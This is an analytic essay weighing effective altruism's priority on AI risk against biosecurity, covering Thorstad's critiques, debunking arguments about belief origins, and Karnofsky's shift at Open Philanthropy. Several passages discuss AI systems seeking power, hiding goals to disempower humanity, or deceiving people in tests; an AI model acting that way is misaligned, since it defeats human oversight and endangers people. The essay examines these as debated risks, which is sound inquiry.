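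Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. The same theorem then implies that most agents would choose to go there. If real AI systems would do so, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If real systems would realise that counting sheep forever is much like being switched off, then we cannot predict what they will do by counting the available states. He adds that there are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the street and only one way to help her, but that this does not make someone who is helping her more likely to harm her. Their behaviour depends on how they came to have their values, and the model leaves out how AI systems learn theirs.

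This is a strong criticism of the theorem, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on it. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because it shows that the model could give the answers a decent person would give but doesn't show what a more powerful system would do. Thorstad notes that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would have no reason to admit it. Ord has made the related point that language models have read so much about human values that the problem is now making them care about ethics rather than teaching it to them.

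Defenders can also reply that a 10% risk requires only a 10% chance that one sufficiently powerful AI system, or a group of them, seizes power, so they don't need to show that most systems would. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that the claim may not help much in predicting behaviour, because it is not always clear which of an agent's options would give it more power. His conclusion is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does little to show whether the risk is 5% or 25%. If biological risk is 2%, AI would be the larger risk at either figure, but at Coefficient Giving's spending ratio the next dollar should go to AI only at the higher one.

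### Thorstad on pandemics

Thorstad is at least as critical of the estimates for pandemics as he is of those for AI, so his argument does not favour biosecurity. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) finds no argument in Ord's chapter that would support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Ord describes dangerous experiments and laboratory leaks, but Thorstad says these show only that a serious pandemic could happen. A thousand-page report for the American government on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous did not mention existential risk, and the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million.

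Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how little it achieved. According to one expert, the Soviets never developed a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord's other example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents but failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Even if it did, he says, its existence would show only that some people have the motive, and Ord needs to show that they will soon have the means.

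One reader replied that Ord was estimating risk over many decades. Biotechnology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is now, and nobody can have direct evidence of that yet. This is a fair objection to relying on past failures, but it does not provide the missing argument for the 1 in 30 estimate. *Critical review of The Precipice* accepts that both dangers would be neglected even if Ord's estimates were much too high, but argues that their size matters because his central claim is that this period is unusually dangerous.

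When Thorstad repeated under Cotra's post that he had trouble getting anyone to explain the biological threat, Snyder-Beattie answered with the example of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they might spread through the environment as well as from person to person. If so, the claim that pathogens tend to leave survivors would be much less reassuring. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, written by someone who had doubted that mirror life could cause a global catastrophe, says that a long scientific report filled in many details of how it might, but remains moderately sceptical. Snyder-Beattie's example answers Thorstad's complaint, though it doesn't establish how probable such a catastrophe is.

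Thorstad's doubts apply to both risks, so they count mainly against the movement's decision to put extinction risks ahead of malaria, and he admires its work on global health. But if he is right, the case for biosecurity would probably weaken less than the case for AI safety, because pandemics have killed millions of people and would be worth preventing even if none could end humanity. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that effective altruists were among the few people warning about pandemics before COVID-19, but he called their focus on existential risk from AI a mistake.

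### Estimates from inside the movement

Sociological critics can object that if social pressure distorted the movement's priorities, it could also have distorted these estimates used to defend them. Ord helped found the movement, Carlsmith and Cotra worked for its largest funder, and Cotra took her biological figure mostly from a colleague.

Thorstad thinks that any forecast reflects a mix of the truth, random error and the biases of the forecaster's community. The harder something is to predict, the less of the forecast reflects the truth. He told Pierson and Gibert that he had seen effective altruists change their estimates together by factors of ten or more, which he took as a sign that they were persuading one another without much new evidence. When he discusses this with effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence either way. He and they still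 disagree about how plausible the claims seemed to begin with, and neither side has further reasons to offer.

Outsiders could help, but academic journals give them little encouragement. One editor who rejected Thorstad's paper on power-seeking worried that publishing a criticism would lend legitimacy to the arguments it attacked. Many of his colleagues see such work as a useful public service, like refuting a conspiracy theory, but not as research. The lack of academic rebuttals is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the estimates are sound. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that some forecasters from outside the movement have compared the two risks and also put biology below AI.

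To challenge AI's lead over biosecurity, the critics need to show a bias that favoured AI. If effective altruists have overestimated AI risk threefold relative to biological risk, Cotra's ratio would fall from 12.5 to about 4.2. AI would still be the larger risk, but Coefficient Giving's spending ratio would then favour giving the next dollar to biosecurity. The overestimate needed to make the two risks equal is a factor of 12.5 on Cotra's figures, but only three on Ord's.

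## When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Critics and defenders of the priority given to AI disagree partly about whether the history of that priority matters. Defenders can accuse the critics of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) illustrates the fallacy with Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease gave Marx his ideas about alienation. Even if it did, that would have no bearing on whether workers are alienated. To reject Marx's view, a critic has to find a flaw in his reasons for it. By the same logic, a researcher who first heard about AI risk from a Harry Potter story may still be right about AI.

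But origins do sometimes matter. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief may be true, but once they remember the coin they have no reason to keep it, because the flip has no connection with the truth. A cause alone doesn't discredit a belief, since every belief has one. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and is also a good reason for it, since parents usually give that name to boys.

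### Oxford, Harvard and inherited beliefs

Most real cases are harder to judge than a coin flip. Gifford Archives' *Paradoxes of Conviction* reproduces a lecture, published in 2000, in which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about one of his own beliefs. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford over Harvard, mostly because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean (such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on something more. W. V. Quine, the leading philosopher at Harvard, denied that anyone could draw this distinction. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad, but then noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine.

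Cohen concluded that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. He developed the worry into an argument that it is irrational to prefer a belief to its rival without good reason, and that you have good reason only if you can justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival belief. Many people would admit, if pressed, that their grounds are no better and that only their upbringing makes the difference, so on this argument their beliefs are irrational. Cohen wasn't sure the argument worked, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it.

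One answer to this doubt is that people inside a community know a deeper case for its views than outsiders do. Gregory Lewis gives this kind of answer when he suggests that the most involved effective altruists favour AI because they have better access to the reasons. Cohen thought such answers fail because the other community probably has an equally deep case for its own view. An effective altruist who had spent the same years among pandemic specialists would presumably have heard better arguments for biosecurity, including some that those specialists don't publish.

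Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that borrows Cohen's title, replies that Cohen confuses what first produced a belief with what sustains it now. People can reconsider what their upbringing taught them, as David Hume did when he gave up his Presbyterian faith. If they keep a belief after reconsidering it, they may do so for good reasons. A student who took up AI safety because her friends had done so might now believe in it because she has worked through each step of Carlsmith's argument. This reply is good but limited, because Boot also accepts that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect on their beliefs, and the student may have learned from those same friends which steps to find plausible.

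### The form of a debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief deserves less confidence because of what produced it. Kahane sets out its form in two premises:

1. A certain cause explains why a person holds the belief.
2. That cause does not track the truth.

If both premises are true, the person is not justified in holding the belief. The second premise requires that the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. She would admire him just as much if he did the opposite, so her praise is not evidence about him.

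The conclusion concerns only whether the person is entitled to the belief. The belief could still be true, and the conclusion does not support its rival. If a critic proved that effective altruists put AI first only because AI jobs pay well, that would not be a reason to think pandemics are more dangerous.

The first premise is also harder to meet than it looks, because the irrelevant cause has to explain the belief so fully that the evidence plays no part. A full explanation of almost any belief will mention something irrelevant. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have studied physics or come to believe in relativity, but this does not cast doubt on relativity. Kahane adds that a person can start with a bad reason and then look for good ones, and that the good ones may be what sustains the belief. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for AI probably casts no more doubt on his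 later conclusions than Einstein's lack of musical talent does on relativity. Tyler John's admission about pay and excitement comes closer to what a debunker needs, though even John gave the extinction argument some weight.

Kahane complains that writers in the humanities and social sciences often propose a surprising origin for some view, treat the proposal as an established fact, and then announce that the view is discredited. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses an imaginary experiment to address how much evidence about a belief's origin it should take to change someone's mind. You watch a video, read some data about whether pets help chronically ill old people, and leave convinced that they do. The experimenters then write to tell you that they showed half the participants a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but they won't say which half you were in.

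You may have been lucky and read the data correctly, but you can't tell from how convincing they looked, because they would have looked convincing either way. There is now about a 50% chance that you misread them, so you should be less confident. One of the experimenters could also have been misled by somebody else's hidden cues, but has no particular reason to think so and doesn't need to worry.

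Vavova draws from this case the general rule that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, where that reason is independent of both the belief and the arguments for it. They don't first have to prove that they are reliable. White had warned that requiring such proof would lead to scepticism about nearly everything, since nobody can check all of their own thinking from outside it. Vavova's rule avoids this problem because it requires revision only in response to specific evidence of error.

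Under this rule, an effective altruist who learns that the movement recruited mostly programmers can't dismiss the worry by repeating the arguments for AI risk, because the programmers may have misjudged those arguments. But critics have to show that a mistake is probable, not just possible. Their evidence so far is much weaker than the experimenters' letter. It includes personal admissions, a network of friendships, and a pattern of recruitment that either bias or good reasoning could have produced. Nobody knows what share of effective altruists would rank pandemics first if the two fields offered the same pay, status and company. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning of an irrelevant influence gives a person reason to investigate a belief further but not to abandon it. The priority given to AI seems to be such a case.

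### What a consensus is worth

Many people rely on the judgment of thoughtful effective altruists, who rank AI first, instead of assessing the arguments for AI risk themselves. This is reasonable if the effective altruists would probably have ranked something else first had AI been the smaller danger. A sociological explanation of their ranking gives a reason to doubt that they would have.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference it makes. Suppose you know nothing about either field and think there is a 50% chance that AI is a larger risk than engineered pandemics. You then learn that a community has studied both and settled on AI. Suppose the community had a 90% chance of settling on AI if AI really is the larger risk, and an 80% chance of doing so if it isn't, because its members like computers and their friends work on AI. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that AI is the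 larger risk is now:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%.

The consensus provides almost no information. If the community had only a 20% chance of settling on AI by mistake, the same calculation would give 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. The table shows two more cases.

| Chance of settling on AI if AI is the larger risk | Chance of settling on AI if it is not | Your estimate after learning of the consensus |
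|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

The second row could describe someone who can't decide whether the sociologists are right. If the community's error rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the average is 50%, and the consensus is still some evidence. The last row describes complete debunking, where the community would have been just as likely to settle on AI whatever the facts, and even then the estimate only returns to its starting value.

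Derek Parfit made the same point about attitudes that evolution gave everyone. As Kahane reports, Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports nor undermines it, except that people can no longer argue that the attitude must be justified because everybody shares it. Everybody would share it whether or not it was justified. Similarly, a strong sociological explanation of the priority given to AI would mean that the consensus no longer counted as evidence for it, and people would have to judge the arguments directly.

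How much anyone should change their mind therefore depends on how they reached their view. A newcomer who trusted the consensus might put the chance at 82%. If she learns that the community was always likely to choose AI, she should fall back to 53%. This will feel to her like strong evidence against AI risk, although she has learned nothing about AI. Someone else might reach 80% by studying the arguments alone. A nearly worthless consensus would raise his estimate to about 82%, so learning about the sociology could lower it by only two points. The critics' findings should be much more troubling to people who defer to the consensus than to people who have weighed the arguments well themselves.

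A consensus counts against a belief only if the community is more likely to reach it when the belief is false. Secrecy in biosecurity might have this effect if it leads a community that argues online to underrate pathogens most when they are most dangerous. If this effect outweighed everything else, learning that effective altruists had chosen AI would push the estimated probability that AI deserves priority slightly below 50%. There is no evidence that the effect is nearly that strong, but it is one of the few influences that would grow stronger as pandemics became more dangerous.

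Near-unanimity shouldn't reassure anyone either. White suggested that worries about irrelevant influences are really worries about disagreement, so Cohen should be troubled because clever people at Harvard disagree with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed an entire country, there would be no dissenters, but citizens who found out would still have reason to worry. If effective altruists who cared more about pandemics drifted away, their departure partly explains the agreement among those who remain.

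### Arguments that rest on judgement

Telling people to set the consensus aside and judge the arguments works best when the arguments don't depend on anyone's authority. An author's vanity or pay doesn't affect whether a mathematical proof is valid. But the comparison between AI and pandemics depends at several points on estimates that nobody can derive from anything firmer, such as Ord's guess of 20% for losing control to an AI more intelligent than people. A reader can follow his reasoning and still not know whether 20% is closer to the truth than 2%.

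Kahane argues that debunking matters most where reasons run out, as they eventually do, and people rely on intuition. If a debunker shows that the intuition came from something unconnected with the truth, the belief may have no other support. Kahane is writing about moral intuitions, such as the feeling that it is wrong to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. A forecast differs because events will eventually test it, but until then the position is similar. Thorstad's discussions with effective altruists ran out of reasons in this way. If years among friends who talk about AI can change how plausible the danger seems, then the history of the belief bears directly on the estimate, and repeating the argument won't help.

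The community may also have filtered who ends up judging the arguments. Kahane discusses a similar possibility in philosophy, involving the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Philosophers mostly agree that people would be right to refuse it, and that this refutes the view that only pleasure matters. The philosopher Tim Mulgan's suggestion, as Kahane describes it, is that this agreement partly reflects who stays in the profession, because many undergraduates aren't convinced and few of those become philosophers. A university group that reads *Superintelligence* could work the same way. If the students who find the book unpersuasive stop coming, then ten years later nearly everyone who knows the arguments well will find them convincing.

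Arguments can go through a similar filter. Suppose ten people spend a year looking for ways AI might destroy humanity, one person spends a year looking for ways a pandemic might, and each finds two good arguments. A reader would then meet twenty arguments about AI and two about pandemics, even though a year of searching was equally productive for either risk. Checking each argument for mistakes won't correct this, because all twenty-two may be sound. The reader would also have to ask how hard people had looked for arguments about each risk. Effective altruism's funders have paid for far more thinking about AI than about pandemics, so this probably affects what effective altruists read, though nobody knows by how much.

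The arguments can still be judged directly. Some parts of the case, such as whether AI systems have deceived people in tests, depend on evidence that a hostile outsider can check. The parts that depend on judgement should be treated as more uncertain than their proponents would naturally assume, and more of those judgements should come from people whom the community did not select.

### The same questions for sceptics

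So far, only the people concerned about AI have had to explain their belief. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor proposed the symmetry principle, which holds that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Until then, many scholars had used social causes to explain only false beliefs and had assumed that true ones needed no such explanation. Under Bloor's principle, anyone who explains concern about AI by friendships, careers and status should look for the same causes behind the dismissal of AI risk.

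Social explanations for dismissing AI risk are also easy to find. In 2015, an academic who took the risk seriously might have worried that colleagues would laugh, because the idea sounded like the plot of a film. A charity worker who had spent a career on malaria had an obvious reason to resent a fashionable cause that competed for donations. Dylan Matthews has since written about the biases behind his own early dismissal of AI risk. Similarly, a biologist may rank engineered viruses above AI partly because biologists know more about viruses.

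Kahane likewise notes that there may be debunking explanations on both sides of a dispute. The same arithmetic applies to both. If respectable academics had a 90% chance of dismissing AI risk when it was unfounded and an 80% chance of dismissing it when it was real, their dismissal should lower a 50% estimate that the risk is real only to about 47%. But the causes needn't be equally strong on each side. A person who thinks about a danger for ten years and a person who rejects it in an afternoon have both been influenced by their surroundings, but the first has had many more chances to come across evidence.

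### Silicon Valley's self-portrait

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in his BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, attributed the fear of AI to the habits of the people who feel it. The essay opens with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose job is to pick strawberries, which sounds harmless until the AI starts to redesign itself (reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022). Chiang found the AI's behaviour familiar because a start-up also pursues one goal obsessively, tries to grow exponentially and hopes to destroy its competitors. Salon (2017) quoted his conclusion that Silicon Valley capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

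Chiang's explanation has the form of a debunking argument. Its premises are that Silicon Valley's business culture led people there to imagine a ruthless machine, and that it would have done so whatever real AI turned out to be like. Chiang supports the second premise by saying that nobody has defined superintelligence well enough to know how it would behave, so it might just as well be a benevolent genie or a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for people to understand. If that were right, people would have had little reason to favor one picture of AI over another, and the one they formed would reflect their own outlook more than the nature of AI.

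The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepted that companies and AI systems might resemble each other, since both can pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value, but he thought it strange to treat the resemblance as evidence against the danger. Nobody concludes that engineers will never build a fusion power plant just because it would resemble a star.

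Alexander also distrusted the psychology. Chiang was in effect accusing a whole region of projection, in which people attribute their own faults to something else. Alexander wrote that he hesitates to diagnose projection even in patients. He described therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must secretly hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. He argued that such explanations are too easy to invent, and to illustrate this he made one up, in which physicists discovered black holes because star physicists suck up university funding that should go to the humanities.

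Unlike most of the other explanations, Chiang's applies specifically to AI, so it would help explain why AI came before pandemics. But Alexander's objection is at least as damaging here. A virus also grows exponentially and does nothing except use up whatever it can reach to make more copies of itself, and technology companies openly hope their products will "go viral". If effective altruists had put engineered pandemics first, a critic could have said just as confidently that Silicon Valley was seeing itself in the virus. Chiang's explanation would have fitted either choice, so it doesn't show why they chose AI.

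Alexander's other main reply was that the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology billionaires did. This is a good answer to the claim that Silicon Valley invented the fear, but a weaker one to the claim that the fear flourished there because it suited the place. Much of effective altruism's money comes from people who made fortunes in technology.

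Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was using the fear of AI to warn about capitalism, so he had no need to show that AI was safe. Others noticed that Alexander had given no direct argument that AI was dangerous. He answered that he would respond to a direct argument if Chiang made one, and referred them to an older guide he had written. Another reader used Chiang's vagueness against him, arguing that if a superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume that most of them are safe to live with. Alexander's post therefore shows that Chiang's explanation proves little, but it does not establish how dangerous AI is.

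### Observations that would separate the accounts

The two accounts make some of the same predictions, including that the people most involved with AI will worry about it most. Three kinds of observation could better help us distinguish between them.

People who had doubted AI risk publicly, or had built a career on another cause, had reasons not to change their minds, so their conversion is some evidence that the arguments are good. Holden Karnofsky, who had put biosecurity first, is the best-known convert. Social pressure can't easily explain the change if sceptics made it before they had colleagues and friends in AI safety, but if they made it afterwards, either social pressure or good arguments could explain it. Researchers would also need to count the people who went from AI to pandemics or gave up on both, and those people have less reason to write about it on the movement's forums.

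Outsiders are useful because they would lose little by disagreeing. Suppose a group with no ties to the movement had a 70% chance of ranking AI first if AI is the larger risk, and a 30% chance if it isn't. These outsiders would miss a real danger more often than the movement would, but their agreement would raise a 50% estimate that AI is the larger risk to 70%. Agreement from the biased community in the earlier example would raise it only to 53%. By the symmetry principle, outsiders' views have causes too, so the best panel would include people from several backgrounds who understood both risks and whose pay didn't depend on the answer.

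The most direct test is whether new evidence could change people's minds. Some worries about AI come close to failing it. If a model misbehaves in a test, that seems to confirm the danger, but if it behaves well, it may only be hiding its goals. It can be reasonable to treat good behaviour as weak evidence of safety. But anyone who would raise their estimate of the danger when a model misbehaves must lower it at least slightly when the model behaves well, or they are counting only the evidence that suits them.

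The same test applies to how effective altruists use their resources. As AI safety gained people and money, someone who had favoured it partly because it was neglected should have become more willing to send the next person or dollar to biosecurity, even if they hadn't changed their mind about which danger was larger. Cotra's advice to generalists fits this pattern, but Coefficient Giving's steady ratio between the two fields in 2024 and 2025 fits it less well.

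## How Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first and then turned to AI

Holden Karnofsky documented his change of mind about AI in unusual detail. In 2012, when Open Philanthropy was still a project within GiveWell, he publicly criticised MIRI. By 2016 he was committing more of his organisation's senior staff time to AI than to any other cause, although biosecurity had ranked first a year earlier. Readers can compare his eventual reasons with what he had earlier said would change his mind.

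### The 2012 criticism

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007 from rationalists such as Carl Shulman. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account Open Philanthropy published in 2016, he recalls finding the subject fascinating and the basic logic easy to follow. But he hesitated because hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed it. He assumed that experts had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them.

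He wrote in GiveWell (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of it. But he didn't think that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a good place to donate.

Donors kept asking about the institute, so in 2012 Karnofsky posted a long criticism of it on LessWrong, where its supporters would see it. He thought the institute's attempt to give a superhuman AI safe goals would probably fail even if done well. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument for the AI's safety before the institute built it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

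He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, but leaves the driving to them. A very intelligent AI might likewise be a "tool" that recommends actions rather than an "agent" that carries them out. He expected the future to differ so much from the institute's scenario that its theories would probably be irrelevant.

Karnofsky agreed that an extremely powerful AI agent would probably be catastrophic. He doubted that anyone needed to build one, or that the institute could help if somebody did. It had few distinguished supporters, and in 2009 it had lost more than a fifth of its annual budget to theft. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of the institute's official reply, and wrote that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his mind.

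Karnofsky thanked Dario Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna, among others, for comments on a draft. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read it too and agreed with much of it. By the end of 2015, Beckstead and Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, and Amodei was soon advising it on AI. So Karnofsky already knew several of the people who would later help him think about AI, but he still published the criticism.

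### What biosecurity's first place meant

In June 2014 Alexander Berger, now the organisation's chief executive, published an early ranking of global catastrophic risks, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014). He put biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) second, and AI third. He liked biosecurity because it combined a familiar danger, natural pandemics, with the more speculative danger of engineered ones. The American government had spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation in the field. A new donor might therefore influence how the government spent a much larger sum.

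On AI, Berger was inclined to defer to experts, most of whom did not seem worried about powerful autonomous machines. Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did and hoped to make it a priority. He was therefore already arguing for AI when his organisation first ranked biosecurity at the top, and did not convert to it later from biosecurity.

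In early 2015, Open Philanthropy made hiring a biosecurity specialist its highest priority among these risks. The staff described biosecurity as the most threatening risk on their list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", but their reasons were also partly practical. Biosecurity was a large, complicated field in which a specialist would be especially useful, while the AI safety field seemed too small to need one. Elon Musk had also just promised $10 million for research on AI risks, and the staff couldn't tell what would still need funding.

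| Date | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First in Berger's ranking | Third in Berger's ranking; Karnofsky rates it higher |
| Early 2015 | Highest priority, with a search for a full-time specialist | In a second group with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that cuts across risks |
| September 2015 | Joint top priority; the search continues | Joint top priority; staff consider a full-time hire |
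| April 2016 | Specialist accepts a job offer; at least $10 million of grants planned | "Major priority", with one full-time specialist and much of two senior generalists' time |

AI moved up during 2015 largely because of one grant. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was using Musk's money to fund research on AI safety. That September, GiveWell reported that the Open Philanthropy team had recommended adding about $1.2 million. The team had spent a lot of time investigating the grant and regretted not using some of that time to look for a biosecurity specialist. This is the clearest recorded case in which AI work at the organisation set biosecurity back, but it only delayed the hire, and a specialist had accepted the job by the following April.

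### Karnofsky's reasons

The most important reason Karnofsky gives is that the expert objections he had expected never appeared. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release in 2014 and thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, only more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it received wide praise, and the AI professor Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no researcher defend his own distinction between tools and agents.

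In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the risks of AI. Many researchers signed an open letter afterwards. The letter was worded broadly, so Karnofsky didn't read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But together with reports from the two people he had sent, it convinced him that experts had no decisive rebuttal to those arguments.

Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's 2012 argument. Researchers were excited about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. This seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and such systems' behavior was hard to explain. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes rapid progress in the field. In an annual image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015,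 below the 5.1% of a trained person. During 2015, Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI much sooner than he had before.

Some of Karnofsky's standards also changed. In 2007 he thought people rarely do much good without feedback loops, meaning repeated chances to try something, see what happens and adjust. Reading history made him less strict. For example, Jeremy Bentham had used fairly simple reasoning to support equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery long before most people agreed. Karnofsky (2016) writes in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had become more interested in logical arguments that have no clear flaws but reach surprising conclusions, a kind of argument he used to distrust.

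This last change helped AI more than biosecurity. Biosecurity, unlike AI safety, already had recognised experts, who got some feedback from outbreaks and exercises. When Karnofsky stopped insisting on expert support and feedback, he removed two obstacles that had held back only AI safety, so AI could rank above biosecurity even if nobody had learned anything new about pandemics.

### When the silence of experts counts

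Critics of the movement can object that Karnofsky changed his standard of evidence. In 2012 he treated the lack of expert support as strong evidence against AI risk, but in 2016 he wrote that he would be less likely to do so in future. If expert support would have been evidence for the claim, its absence should be at least weak evidence against it.

How much the experts' silence should count depends on whether they had thought about the question. Suppose they had studied it carefully, and had a 90% chance of staying silent if the worry was unfounded but only a 30% chance if it was sound. Their silence would lower a 50% estimate that the worry was sound to 25% (0.3 / 1.2). But if they had never considered the question, they would probably stay silent either way. If the chance of silence was 95% when the worry was unfounded and 90% when it was sound, the estimate would fall only to about 49%.

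Karnofsky decided that AI researchers had mostly not thought about the long-term dangers, or were afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. That is a good reason to give their silence less weight. Support from people like Russell was also the sort of endorsement he had said in 2012 might change his mind.

However, he learned much of this from friends in the field, who told him what their colleagues thought. In spring 2016, the Open Philanthropy team, which was still part of GiveWell, tried to check it more widely. It contacted 35 AI researchers it didn't know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. Most hadn't spent much time on the subject and seemed broadly supportive, and fewer were strongly sceptical than the team had expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations therefore support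 Karnofsky's belief that few researchers had examined the question, but are weaker evidence that the best-informed critics had no good answer.

### A conversion others can check

Karnofsky's change of mind is close to ideal evidence for defenders of prioritising AI, because he had already published his doubts in his criticism of MIRI. The reception of *Superintelligence*, the open letter and the progress in deep learning were all public, so anyone could judge whether they supported his conclusion. He was also more open about his uncertainty than most converts are, writing that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones and that people who still held his former views were not necessarily unreasonable.

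This defence supports his claim that AI risk deserved serious attention better than it supports the higher priority he gave AI in 2016. He said that priority depended on there being at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Without that belief, he thought, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority.

Karnofsky had some public evidence for the 10% figure. In one survey of leading AI researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines would be able to do the work of most human professions as well as a typical person. But he thought many respondents had answered without much thought, and he relied more on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems in AI remained unsolved. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective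 altruism, and acknowledged that they were early in their careers and not representative of their field.

He didn't expect to persuade readers of this part. He could think of no way for an outsider to reach his view except by becoming a technical expert or forming "high-trust relationships with technical advisors". The public evidence explains why he took AI seriously, but much of the support for putting it first came from private conversations with friends.

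In the same 2016 post, he listed other developments that might transform the world within 20 years. He wrote that most were not much more likely than transformative AI, with pandemics the main exception. Although he thought a pandemic was more likely, he favoured AI because of its effect on other technologies and because it was neglected.

### The house in San Francisco

Karnofsky expected readers to suspect that his friends had changed his mind. In his Open Philanthropy account, he called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". GiveWell had moved to San Francisco in 2013. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and knew many more people in the movement than he did. His other housemates sympathised with effective altruism but weren't closely involved. Otherwise, he wrote, he had little social contact with the community, though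 he met many of its members through work.

Karnofsky's phrase "relatively minor" is hard to interpret, because four months earlier he had called his three main technical advisers close friends whom he knew through GiveWell and effective altruism. He may not have counted them as members of the community, but their influence on his view of AI was clearly large. He also considered whether stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people had kept him sceptical for too long. It didn't feel to him as though they had, but he could have been honest about this and still wrong.

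The order of events partly supports the critics. Karnofsky says his views began to change with GiveWell's move to San Francisco in 2013, when he started to meet more people who worked in AI. In June 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, he already guessed that researchers were neglecting AI risk without good reason. The book's reception then changed his mind more than anything else did, but conversations in San Francisco had already prepared him to see it that way. If GiveWell had moved to Washington instead, he would probably have met fewer machine learning researchers and more people who plan for pandemics.

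He also came to trust the community more as he spent time with it. He found that its members gave positive arguments that disaster was fairly likely, where he had expected them to appeal to tiny chances of enormous harm. Shulman's knowledge and critical reading especially impressed him. Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy's own research had led it to causes the community already favoured, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, which he took as a sign of the community's good judgement.

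That agreement is less impressive because the research wasn't independent. Berger reported in 2014 that most of the people he could find who compared global catastrophic risks with one another had ties to effective altruism. Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy hired to work on AI, had worked at Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. These were sensible people to consult about an obscure subject, but they were unlikely to conclude that it didn't matter. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about giving AI so much priority.

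None of this shows that immersion caused the change. Karnofsky had known rationalists since 2007 and remained unconvinced for years, partly because he enjoyed their style of argument and worried that this made him too easy to persuade. But he began spending more time with them just as he became less wary of their influence, and we can't tell from his account how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from closer friendships.

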